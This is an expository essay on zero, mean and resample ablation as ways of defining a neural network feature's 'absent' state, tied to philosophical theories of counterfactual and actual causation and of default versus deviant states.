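# Zero, mean and resample ablation as definitions of a feature's default state

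## Why a claim about an absent feature needs a reference value

A gardener promises to water some flowers but doesn't, and the flowers die. Most people would say that the gardener's failure killed them. This claim is about something that did not happen, so if it is true, it is true by comparison with another course of events, in which the gardener waters the flowers and they live. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, wrote that the difference a cause makes "must be a difference from what would have happened without it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

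To learn whether part of an artificial neural network matters, researchers replace the value it computes with another value, let the network recompute everything that follows, and see whether the output changes. This is called ablation. They can't simply remove the value, because the later calculations need some number in its place. Researchers usually choose zero, the part's average value, or the value it had on some other input. These choices can give different results, and there is no agreement on which of them, if any, counts as the part being absent.

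### Absences and their alternatives

The phrase "the gardener did not water the plant" names the missing action, so the alternative is easy to identify. It is harder to identify from a positive description, such as "the gardener was napping." *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* takes up a remark by Lewis about such cases: the plant's death depends on the gardener's not watering it but not on the nap, since a gardener who had stayed awake might have watched the news instead. The plant lives in some of the alternatives to napping and dies in others, so we can't say what would have happened without the nap until we specify what the gardener would have been doing.

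Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* gives the example of a railway switch with three settings: "broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there fast. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive compared with broken, but not compared with express, since they would have arrived either way. Schaffer concludes that a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*", where c\* is the contrast value. Schaffer's rough test for such a claim is whether e\* would have occurred if c\* had occurred.

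Lewis and others hold that context decides only which true causal claims are worth making. Schaffer replies that the claim about express strikes people as false, not as true but irrelevant. This dispute matters little for ablation, because a researcher who changes the contrast value can get a different measurement, whatever the word "cause" means.

Even in the gardener example, naming the alternative leaves open which omissions count as causes. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but few people blame her. In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) considers the simplest definition, on which the absence of a kind of event caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have occurred had such an event occurred. Beebee objects that this counts far too many absences as causes, including the failure of people on the other side of the world to water a stranger's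 orchids. One response is to classify states as default or deviant, and to count the gardener's omission as deviant and the Queen's as default.

### What there is to ablate

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way for a given input. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which work on each position separately. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every component adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total.

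A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a statement being false. Researchers measure it as the activation of a neuron, of a direction in activation space, or of an element in a learned dictionary of such directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any subspace of a representation, and leaves open whether the subspace means anything to people until there is further evidence.

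*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes neurons and directions in the same form. Each has a fixed vector $\omega_r$ and a coefficient $a_r(x)$ that depends on the input $x$, and each adds $a_r(x)\,\omega_r$ to the residual stream. A feature's activation is then the single number $a_r(x)$, and ablating the feature means overwriting that number.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, liken ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region helps show what the region does. The comparison is only partial because an ablated part of a network, unlike destroyed tissue, still sends a signal to the rest of the network, and the researcher chooses that signal.

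### Equations, interventions and dependence

Structural equations make the comparison exact. Each variable gets one equation, which fixes its value either outright or from the values of other variables. For the flowers two variables are enough. Let $W$ be 1 if the gardener waters and 0 if not, and let $D$ be 1 if the flowers die and 0 if they live. Then

$$W = 0, \qquad D = 1 - W,$$

and so $D = 1$. The second equation runs in one direction only: watering settles whether the flowers die, and their dying does not settle whether anyone watered them. An intervention strikes out the equation for one variable, puts a chosen value there and leaves the other equations alone. With $W = 1$ in place of $W = 0$, the second equation gives $D = 0$. The death therefore counterfactually depends on the missing water. In the general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, $Y$ depends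 on $X$ when there is some value of $X$ other than the actual one that would have given $Y$ a different value.

A forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, fits this scheme well. Ahmad and colleagues treat it as a deterministic structural model, with the prompt as external input and the coefficients $a_r(x)$ as internal variables. An ablation is then an intervention in the strict sense. It is also an unusually clean one, because the equations are the network's own arithmetic and the researcher can run them again, which is impossible in the case of last summer's flowers.

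But the general definition is too easy to satisfy when applied to activations. In the garden example, $W$ has two values, so "some other value" can only mean 1. An activation can take any value on the number line, and a large enough one will usually disturb the output. Taken literally, the definition would count nearly every feature with a path to the output as a cause of it. To make a useful claim, one has to specify the other value.

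More elaborate theories of causation also need a reference value. Counterfactual dependence fails as a full account of causation when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle, but Billy has also thrown a rock that would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handle such cases by holding other facts fixed, here the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and then changing Suzy's throw. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies their definition to single predictions of neural networks. The candidate causes are features of the input, and the test still sets each one to an alternative value.

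### The effect relative to a baseline

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}(x)$ for the output of a model on input $x$, and $\mathcal{M}_A(x, b)$ for its output on the same input when a part $A$ has the value $b$ in place of its actual value $A(x)$. In that notation the effect of the activation on this input, relative to the baseline $b$, is

$$E_b(x) = \mathcal{M}(x) - \mathcal{M}_A(x, b).$$

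The output here has to be a single number, such as the raw score (logit) of one token or the gap between the scores of two. The three usual baselines are these:

- Zero ablation: $b = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $b$ is the average of $A(x')$ over inputs $x'$ from a reference distribution.
- Resample ablation: $b = A(x')$ for one other input $x'$, which the researcher draws from the reference distribution.

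Whether a feature counts as causing a behavior can depend on the reference value used for its absence. As a made-up example, suppose a model's score for refusing a request is $10 + 2a$, where $a$ is the activation of some feature, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 13. On one request $a = 3$, so the score is 16 and the model refuses. Suppose also that the feature's average is 2 and that its value on another request is 5. Zero ablation lowers the score to 10, an effect of 6, and the model complies. Mean ablation lowers it to 14, an effect of 2, and the model still refuses. Resample ablation with the value from the other request raises the score to 20, an effect of −4, so the feature appears to have been holding the refusal back. The feature therefore caused the refusal when compared with a value of zero, but not when compared with its average.

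The subscript $b$ is easy to omit in practice. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the reference distribution and the metric among the choices that studies often leave implicit although results depend on them. The subscript $A$ also needs care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing an attention head on a copying task. One zeroed the head's own contribution. The other, which is a natural way to write the code, zeroed channels after the network had already mixed all the heads together. Across heads, the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. Both methods used zero as the baseline but applied it at different points in the network.

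### One input or many

$E_b(x)$ is defined for a single input, so it bears on actual causation, the relation between particular events or states in one case, as when this gardener's failure killed these flowers. Most ablation studies instead report an average over many inputs, which is closer to a general claim such as "drought kills flowers". Li and Janson, for instance, define a component's importance as the increase in expected loss over a whole task when the component is ablated. Their loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's.

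An average effect can hide what happened on a particular input. If a feature raises a score by 6 on one input and lowers it by 6 on another, its mean effect is zero. A loss avoids this cancellation because it counts distance in either direction, but it doesn't distinguish raising from lowering. A feature that decides one answer in a thousand will look unimportant by either measure, even though an explanation of that answer should mention it.

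Joshi and colleagues place interventional and counterfactual claims on different rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. An interventional question is whether changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, while a counterfactual question is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. They consider counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That seems too strong where the activation and the replacement value are both fixed in advance, because the researcher can rerun the prompt with the new value and see whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept, in their worked example, that such a counterfactual holds for the one forward pass. The rerun cannot establish that other prompts would behave alike, or that the activation represents refusal rather than something that tends to accompany it.

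Unlike zero ablation, mean and resample ablation take the reference value $b$ from other inputs, so a feature's measured effect on one prompt depends partly on which other prompts the researcher collected. Resample ablation also gives a spread of effects on the same prompt, one for each input that could have supplied $b$.

### "Ablated" as a single state

The theory of causal abstraction gives the most general formal treatment of ablation, but its simple model of ablation leaves out the choice of $b$. The theory specifies when a simple causal model, with a few variables that people can understand, is a faithful simplification of a complicated one such as a network. Geiger and colleagues model ablation with three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$, and a two-valued variable $Z$ that records whether the ablation has taken place. Both $X$ and $Z$ feed into $Y$. When $Z = 0$, $Y$ is whatever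 the network would produce, and when $Z = 1$, $Y$ is the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects from a network without the concept, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs once the concept "dog" is gone. If the ablated network behaves exactly this way, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, and the erasure has worked.

The rule that connects the network to $Z$ sets $Z$ to 0 exactly when the ablated part has the value that the current input gives it, and to 1 otherwise. Zero, the mean, a value from another input and a number that the network never produces therefore all count as $Z = 1$, provided they differ from the actual value. In the refusal example, the baselines 0 and 2 both give $Z = 1$, but the model complies under one and refuses under the other, so no single prediction for $Z = 1$ can fit both.

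This is not an error in the theory, because the researcher specifies a particular ablation when setting up the comparison. Geiger and colleagues also write that ablation studies try to find out whether a model uses a concept, without describing how. But the word "ablated", like "not napping", covers many states. The rule also gives an odd result when a feature is already at exactly zero, as many learned features are on most inputs. Zero ablation then changes nothing, and the rule assigns $Z = 0$, as if no ablation had taken place. With the mean as the baseline, ablation moves the same feature on the same input from zero to a positive value, and this counts as removing it.

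So we need a further reason to prefer one baseline to another. Li and Janson propose that an ablated part should carry no information about the input, which means that the replacement value must be statistically independent of $x$. Adding random noise to the original activation fails this requirement, because part of the original survives. Zero, the mean and an independently resampled value all meet it, so it does not settle which value of $b$ should count as the feature's absence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. The mean is the part's average activation, but the part may never take that value. A resampled value is one that the part does produce, but it may come from an input where the feature is strongly present.

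## Default and deviant states in theories of actual causation

A researcher who has a neural network's weights knows all of its equations and can compute its output for any value of any activation. Several philosophers argue that this knowledge would not settle what caused what in a particular case, because two situations can have the same equations and the same actual values although people judge the causes differently. They conclude that a theory of actual causation must also specify which states are defaults and which are deviant, meaning departures from a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* traces this approach to Hart and Honoré's treatment of causation in the law.

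### Two stories with the same equations

Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, compares two stories. In the one called Preemptive Overdetermination, the CIA and the British intelligence service MI6 each send an agent to kill a foreign president. The MI6 agent gives poison to the president's chef. The CIA agent, who had planned to set off explosives in the palace, sees this and gives up the plan. The chef puts the poison in the food, and the president eats it and dies. Let $M$ be 1 if the MI6 agent provides poison, $P$ be 1 if there is poison in the food, $E$ be 1 if the explosives go off, and $D$ be 1 if the president dies. Each variable is otherwise 0. With $\lnot$ for "not" and $\lor$ for "or", the equations are

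$$M = 1, \qquad P = M, \qquad E = \lnot M, \qquad D = P \lor E.$$

In Tornado, Aunt Em sees a tornado approaching the farm and runs to the storm cellar. The tornado destroys the house, but the cellar protects her. Let $T$ be 1 if there is a tornado, $C$ be 1 if Aunt Em is in the cellar, $H$ be 1 if the house is still standing, and $S$ be 1 if she survives. She needs either the cellar or a standing house, so

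$$T = 1, \qquad C = T, \qquad H = \lnot T, \qquad S = C \lor H.$$

The variables match one for one:

| Preemptive Overdetermination | Tornado | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| $M$: the MI6 agent provides poison | $T$: there is a tornado | 1 |
| $P$: there is poison in the food | $C$: Aunt Em is in the cellar | 1 |
| $E$: the explosives go off | $H$: the house is still standing | 0 |
| $D$: the president dies | $S$: Aunt Em survives | 1 |

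Yet the MI6 agent's poison seems to have caused the president's death, while the tornado does not seem to have caused Aunt Em's survival, since she survived in spite of it. No theory built only from equations and actual values can give both answers.

Simple counterfactual dependence correctly implies that the tornado did not cause Aunt Em's survival, since without it the house would have stood and she would have lived anyway. But it also wrongly implies that the poison did not cause the president's death, since without it the explosives would have killed the president. Halpern and Pearl's method, which holds other facts fixed, has the opposite problem. If we hold fixed that the explosives don't go off and remove the poison, the president lives, so the poison correctly counts as a cause. But if we hold fixed that the house is in ruins and remove the tornado, Aunt Em is not in the cellar and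 dies, so the tornado wrongly counts as a cause of her survival.

Gallow shows that the example doesn't depend on the odd variable $H$, which is 1 when nothing has happened to the house. Two models are isomorphic if we can pair off their values so that the equations correspond and actual values go with actual values, whichever value we label 1. We can also relabel a feature's values in a network. In the made-up refusal example, the model's score was $10 + 2a$. If we define $a' = 2 - a$, the score is $14 - 2a'$, which is the same computation, but $a' = 0$ now means that $a$ is 2. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether zero is the feature's "off" state.

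Blanchard and Schaffer have replied to similar cases by criticizing one of the models. Gallow grants that the equations simplify the stories, but finds it easy to imagine the stories really being that simple and sees no reason to distrust our judgments when we do.

Ned Hall made the same point with diagrams of imaginary neurons, which either fire or stay dormant, and these need no simplifying. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, compares two of them. In the first network, neuron C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. C also blocks a backup neuron, B, that would otherwise make E fire. In the second, which Hall calls a short circuit, C makes B fire, which threatens to make E fire, but C also makes D fire, and D keeps E dormant. If we choose suitably which state of each neuron to label 1, the two networks have identical equations and values. Yet C's firing causes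 E to fire in the first network, while in the short circuit it does not cause E to stay dormant, since C itself created the threat that it removed. The difference is that E fires in the first network and stays dormant in the second.

Gallow adds that a theory that relies on defaults is incomplete without an independent account of what they are. Otherwise, one could label the states to fit the verdict.

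### Hall: what a thing does when nothing acts on it

In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Hall proposes that the default state of a thing is what it does when nothing acts on it. His test for causation uses default states to replace some of the events that occurred, then checks whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. The proposal is easy to apply to imaginary neurons that stay dormant unless another neuron stimulates them, since being dormant is then the default and firing is deviant.

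For other things, we need a way to tell what they would do if nothing acted on them. One way is to imagine the thing in an otherwise empty environment. This fails for people. A person with no air or warmth soon dies, so the test makes death the default and survival the deviant state that needs a cause. In most stories about poison, we assume instead that people go on living unless something kills them.

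Another definition equates the default state with no change, but a swinging pendulum is a counterexample because it keeps moving without any further push. Its default is to keep changing position, so if someone catches it, its stillness is the deviant state.

Neither counterexample refutes the basic proposal, since we still seem to know what people and pendulums do when left alone. But we know this from experience with them rather than from a general test that we could apply to an unfamiliar object. This seriously limits applying the proposal to activations, because we have no comparable everyday knowledge of what a direction in a language model does when nothing acts on it.

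### Hitchcock: self-sustaining states

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, accepts that identifying default values requires background knowledge. A default value is the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. It is typically a self-sustaining state, one that persists unless something disturbs it, and a scientific or everyday theory identifies which states are like this. In Aristotle's physics the default velocity of an object is zero, while in Newton's it is the velocity the object had just before.

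Defaults can depend on a thing's history. Hitchcock's example is Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead. Being alive is the default for the victim in a murder story, but Lazarus starts out dead, and we expect him to stay dead unless someone intervenes. Defaults can also depend on the level of description. A physiologist, who sees how much work a body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default.

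According to Hitchcock's rules of thumb, temporary events and human actions that require voluntary movement tend to be deviant, and we usually want an explanation for a deviant outcome but not for a default one. Defaults often coincide with absences, but not always. For example, poison kills only if the victim's digestion carries it into the bloodstream. Digestion is a process rather than an absence, but it continues unless something interferes, so Hitchcock counts it as a default and therefore as a background condition of the death.

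Hitchcock's theory uses the distinction between default and deviant states in a principle he calls the Principle of Sufficient Reason, after Leibniz. It holds that if everything that affects a variable is in its default state, the variable will be in its default state too. Hitchcock does not suppose that every causal model obeys this principle, and the interesting question is which parts of a model do.

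To test whether $X$ caused $Y$, Hitchcock considers the set containing $X$, $Y$ and every variable on a path from $X$ to $Y$. The set is self-contained if, with everything outside it at its actual value, each variable that has causes in the set takes a default value whenever all of those causes do. His main claim is that in a self-contained set, $X$ caused $Y$ if and only if $Y$ counterfactually depends on $X$. In other sets, causation and counterfactual dependence can occur without each other, and we may need a more elaborate theory.

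The test gives the right results for Gallow's two stories. In Tornado, if there is no tornado, Aunt Em is not in the cellar, the house stands and she lives, all of which are defaults. The set is self-contained and her survival does not depend on the tornado, so the tornado did not cause it. In Preemptive Overdetermination, the default is for the MI6 agent to do nothing. The CIA agent then sets off the explosives, which is deviant. The set is not self-contained, so the lack of dependence doesn't show that the poison was harmless, and we can instead use the method of holding the explosives fixed.

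The theory also explains why omissions seem different from other causes. In the gardener model, $D = 1 - W$, not watering is a default and the flowers' death is deviant. The pair is not self-contained, because a default leads to a deviant outcome. Something outside the pair, such as dry weather, must also contribute, and the omission matters only because of it. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence and declines to say whether it is real causation.

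Hitchcock presents his overall claim as a strong tendency in people's judgments that other considerations may sometimes override. When a variable has many values, some changes to it will alter the outcome and others will not. Hitchcock gives no general answer about which changes count, and this is the gap that matters most for ablation.

### Halpern and Hitchcock: comparing whole worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, keep the method of holding facts fixed and add a restriction on the alternatives. They define a world as an assignment of values to all the variables in a model, and they rank worlds by how normal they are. The ranking may be partial, so two worlds can be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

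To show that something was a cause, one has to produce a witness, a world in which the candidate cause has a different value and the effect does not occur. Halpern and Hitchcock add the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world. They connect this requirement with a finding by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller that when people imagine how an event might have been avoided, they tend to change the exceptional parts of the situation rather than the routine ones.

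Suppose someone lights a match and starts a fire. The fire would not have happened without the match or without oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match, which is normal. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is less normal than what actually happened, so the oxygen does not count as a cause. If the fire starts in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the normality ranking changes and the oxygen can count as a cause.

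This also gives an answer for Gallow's stories, though it takes more care. The witness for the poison is a world in which neither agent acts and the president lives, which is more normal than an assassination. The witness for the tornado is a world with no tornado, an empty cellar, a ruined house and a dead Aunt Em. This world fails the requirement, even though its weather is more normal than the actual weather. Halpern and Hitchcock address the same difficulty in a story about two bodyguards, one of whom poisons a drink only after the other has added the antidote. They rank how one variable depends on another as well as the values themselves, so a bodyguard who would add poison with no antidote present is more abnormal than one who adds it only when it is harmless. Likewise, a house that collapses without a tornado is more abnormal than one that collapses in a tornado. The witness for the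 tornado is therefore more normal than the actual world in one respect and less normal in another, which makes the two worlds incomparable.

That is a reasonable ranking, but a reader who did not already know the right verdict might not have thought of it. Halpern and Hitchcock present this flexibility as an advantage, because it lets them represent disagreements between people who accept the same equations. Their example is a neighbor who does not water a homeowner's flowers in hot weather. The flowers would have lived if the neighbor had watered them or if the weather had been cool, and philosophers have taken at least four positions on the neighbor:

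- Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes. This corresponds to ranking inaction above action, so that the world in which the neighbor waters is less normal than the actual one.
- Lewis and Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes. This corresponds to ranking the world in which the neighbor waters nearly or quite as high as the world in which the weather is cool, so that the omission and the heat are about equally good causes. The same then goes for every other neighbor who could have watered the flowers.
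- Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. Watering can be as normal as not watering, but cool weather is much more normal than either, so the heat is the better cause.
- McGrath makes the answer depend on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers. A promise raises the rank of the world in which the neighbor does so.

Dowe and Hall's position suggests that the theory makes causation a matter of degree. A candidate with a more normal witness is a better cause, and people asked for "the" cause tend to name the best one.

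The equations alone determine what would happen under each change, and the ranking only selects which changes bear on a claim about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the equations as objective, but accept that actual causation depends partly on people's norms and interests. Similarly, in ablation the network determines the effect $E_b(x)$ for every replacement value $b$, and a view about what is normal could only help in choosing $b$. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, replacing an ordinary activation with an extraordinary one would not show that the ordinary one was a cause, however much the output changed.

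### Frequency, rules and function

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish several senses of "normal". In the statistical sense, a state is normal if it is the most common one or is at or near the average. In the prescriptive sense, it is normal if it conforms to a rule, such as a moral principle, a law or an office policy. Organisms and machines also have norms of proper functioning. A heart or a car engine is supposed to work in a certain way, and a failure to do so is a malfunction rather than a wrongdoing.

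These senses often agree, and people confuse them. Halpern and Hitchcock mention schools that once forced left-handed children to write with the right hand, as if what most people do were what everyone should do.

An experiment by Knobe and Fraser separates the effect of rules from that of frequency. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants are allowed to take and professors are not, though both groups usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take down an important message. Participants rated how far they agreed that one of the two had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating for the professor was 2.2, while participants on the whole disagreed that the assistant had caused it. The rule can explain this difference, but frequency can't easily do so, since both groups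 usually take pens.

The effect was smaller when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7. The professor's average rating was 4.05 and the assistant's was 2.51, so the typical participant was roughly neutral about the professor. When professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. This suggests that people judge causes partly by comparing them with one another, as a graded theory would predict.

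The same researchers also asked whether the statistical sense concerns what is typical for the individual or for the population the individual belongs to. An average over activations raises the same question, and it can be normal only in the statistical sense. Suppose that a feature detects dangerous requests and that most prompts are harmless. A high activation on a dangerous request is then statistically unusual, but it is how the feature should work, and a low activation would be a malfunction. If "normal" meant working properly, the average over all prompts would poorly describe the feature's normal state on a dangerous request.

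### States with more than two values

Most of the examples so far involve variables with two values, which makes it easy to call one the default and the other deviant. Activations can take many values. For such variables, Gallow proposes ordering the values from more to less default instead of sorting them into two groups.

Gallow considers the president's chef, who might do nothing ($C^* = 0$), prepare a normal meal ($C^* = 1$) or prepare a poisoned one ($C^* = 2$). If we suppose that the chef did not prepare a poisoned meal, we naturally imagine a normal meal, not the chef shooting the president or putting on *West Side Story*. So the normal meal is more default than the poisoned one. If we suppose that the chef did not prepare a normal meal, we naturally imagine the chef doing nothing, so doing nothing is more default still.

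The choice of alternative therefore depends on the actual state. For the poisoned meal, the most natural alternative is the next more default state rather than the most default one available. An analogous rule for ablation would choose the replacement value based on the actual activation. It might lower a very high activation to an ordinary level and an ordinary one to zero. None of the three standard baselines depends on the actual activation.

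Gallow also observes that we know how to imagine a deviant state away but often don't know how to imagine a default one away. If Ali is just standing about and someone asks you to suppose otherwise, you will probably want to know what Ali is doing instead. Gallow treats this uncertainty as a sign that a state is a default. The same uncertainty arose with the gardener's nap. It also arises with features that are zero on most inputs. If such a feature is active, "suppose it were not" obviously means that it is at zero, but if it is at zero, "suppose it were not at zero" could refer to any other number.

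Gallow's other tests for a default are similarly informal. A default is a state we would naturally describe by saying nothing happened, or one we expect to persist if we leave it alone. These tests distinguish the poison case from the tornado case. The CIA agent's inaction, $E = 0$, is a default, while the matching value in Tornado, $H = 0$, is deviant because it represents the destruction of a house. Gallow builds the distinction between default and deviant states into rules for tracing a process from a cause to its effects.

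Some variables have no default at all. Gallow describes a light with two wires, left and right, and a switch that determines which of them carries the current. Filipa moves the switch from right to left in the morning, Phoebe turns on the power in the evening, and the light comes on. The equations for the switch and the wires have the same form as those for the poison and the explosives, but Phoebe can take credit for the light and Filipa can't. Both positions of the switch are states that persist until someone moves it, and if we imagine that it isn't in one position, we put it in the other. Neither counts as the absence of the other, and all we can do is compare them. The theories thus leave three possible answers to the question of what a thing's default state is:

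| Idea of a default | What the default is | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert (Hall; Hitchcock; Gallow) | What a thing does, or the state it stays in, when nothing acts on it | A dormant neuron | Identifying it takes prior knowledge of the thing, as with living people and pendulums |
| Typical (Halpern and Hitchcock) | What is usual, required or part of working properly | Oxygen in the air | Frequency, rules and function can disagree |
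| None (Gallow's switch) | No value is more default than another | A switch at left or right | A causal claim has to name its alternative |

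## Zero ablation: absence as no activity

Zero ablation is the simplest of the three methods. It fits Hall's idea that a thing's default is what it does when nothing acts on it, because a part with zero activation seems to be at rest. This is true of only some parts of a network.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with introducing zero ablation for attention heads in 2019. They zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that zeroing most of them made little difference. Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for its main experiments, and its conclusions also held under mean ablation.

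### What zeroing takes away

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, write the output of an MLP block as

$$m(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adds its own constant from $b_1$, and applies the activation function $\sigma$ to get its activation $a_i(x)$. The neuron then contributes $a_i(x)$ times a fixed vector $w_i$, which is a column of $W_2$. The block's output is therefore $b_2 + \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$, and zeroing neuron $j$ removes only the term $a_j(x)\,w_j$. Zeroing every neuron in the block still leaves $b_2$, whereas zeroing the block's output removes $b_2$ too.

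An attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors from the current and earlier positions, and adds a transformed version of this average to the residual stream. Zeroing the head replaces its output with a vector of zeros. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to deleting the head, because every component acts on the residual stream only by adding to it. This counts in favor of zero ablation, because someone could build the ablated network by leaving out that head.

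But an attention head can't easily output zero by itself. Its attention weights must add up to 1, so it always reads from somewhere, even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. To output nothing, it has to put its weight on positions whose value vectors are close to zero or cancel out.

For learned features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

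$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero or positive, and $b$ is a bias vector that is the same for every input. Zeroing feature $j$ gives

$$\hat{x}_{-j} = b + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i(x)\,d_i = \hat{x} - f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

so the bias is untouched. Suppose that $b = (10, 0)$, and that two features with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have activations 2 and 3. The reconstruction is $(12, 3)$. Zeroing the second feature gives $(12, 0)$, and zeroing both gives $(10, 0)$. Zeroing the original vector would give $(0, 0)$.

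The autoencoder outputs its bias, $b$, when no features are active. Zero ablation of a feature therefore uses $b$ as the baseline for absence, while zero ablation of a whole component uses the origin. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ also differs from the original $x$ by an error, $x - \hat{x}$. A researcher can change only the feature by subtracting $f_j(x)\,d_j$ from $x$, which keeps both the error and the bias.

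### Where zero is an off state

Zero is most plausibly an off state in networks that use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with a negative input adds nothing to later layers, like the dormant neuron in Hall's diagrams. Features in a sparse autoencoder are similar, since training pushes them to be zero on most inputs. Zeroing an active feature puts it in its usual state, so zero is both the inert and the typical default.

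In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three image classifiers with ReLU neurons. They found that fixing a unit at its mean activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. A likely explanation is that a usually inactive unit has a small positive mean, so fixing it there adds a signal on all the inputs where it would otherwise output zero.

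The comparison with a dormant neuron is still imperfect, because a ReLU neuron's activation depends on its own constant from $b_1$ as well as on other neurons. If this constant is 2 and all the neuron's inputs are zero, its activation is 2, and it takes a negative input to bring it to zero. By Hall's definition, the neuron's default would then be 2, and zero would be a deviant state.

Attention heads can also be nearly off on some inputs. Guo and colleagues found that zeroing the output of one head in Llama-2-7B affected the model's loss on computer code from GitHub but not on Wikipedia text. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They tried twelve ways to identify inactive heads for each input, zeroed those heads, and measured accuracy on MMLU,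 a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Earlier work looked for heads that put most of their attention on the first token, but this test missed more than 7% of inactive heads. An inactive head's output is already close to zero, so it is unsurprising that zero ablation has little effect. The experiment does show that later layers don't depend on the small output that ablation removes.

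### Where zero is an ordinary value

Many current language models don't use ReLU. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give the formula for the gated design that Llama and similar models use. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate $g$ and a signal $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

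If $g = -10$, the first factor is about $-0.0005$, so the activation is close to zero for any ordinary $u$, much like an off state. If $g = 3$, the gate is open and the first factor is about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when $u = 2$, about $-5.7$ when $u = -2$, and zero when $u = 0$, so zero is just the middle of the neuron's range.

Directions in activation space raise the same problem. Suppose true statements have an activation of 4 along some direction and false ones have $-4$. Setting the activation to zero produces a state halfway between true and false, rather than making a statement untrue. Perhaps no real statement produces this state, and later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they process true or false statements.

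Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined neurons inside attention heads, whose activations can be positive or negative. Most neurons' activations are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority aren't, including one neuron whose distribution has two peaks, neither at zero. The researchers suggest that each neuron has a "default-mode" activation, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this value adds noise. They estimate this value as the neuron's most common activation, so they use how often a value occurs as evidence that it is the neuron's inactive value.

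They tested this by ablating a random half of these neurons. Before ablation, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48.0% when the ablated neurons were set to zero and to 51.3% when each was set to its most common value. In an image model, the choice of value made no significant difference. The small gap in Mistral is consistent with zero being a good estimate of the resting value for most neurons and a bad one for a few.

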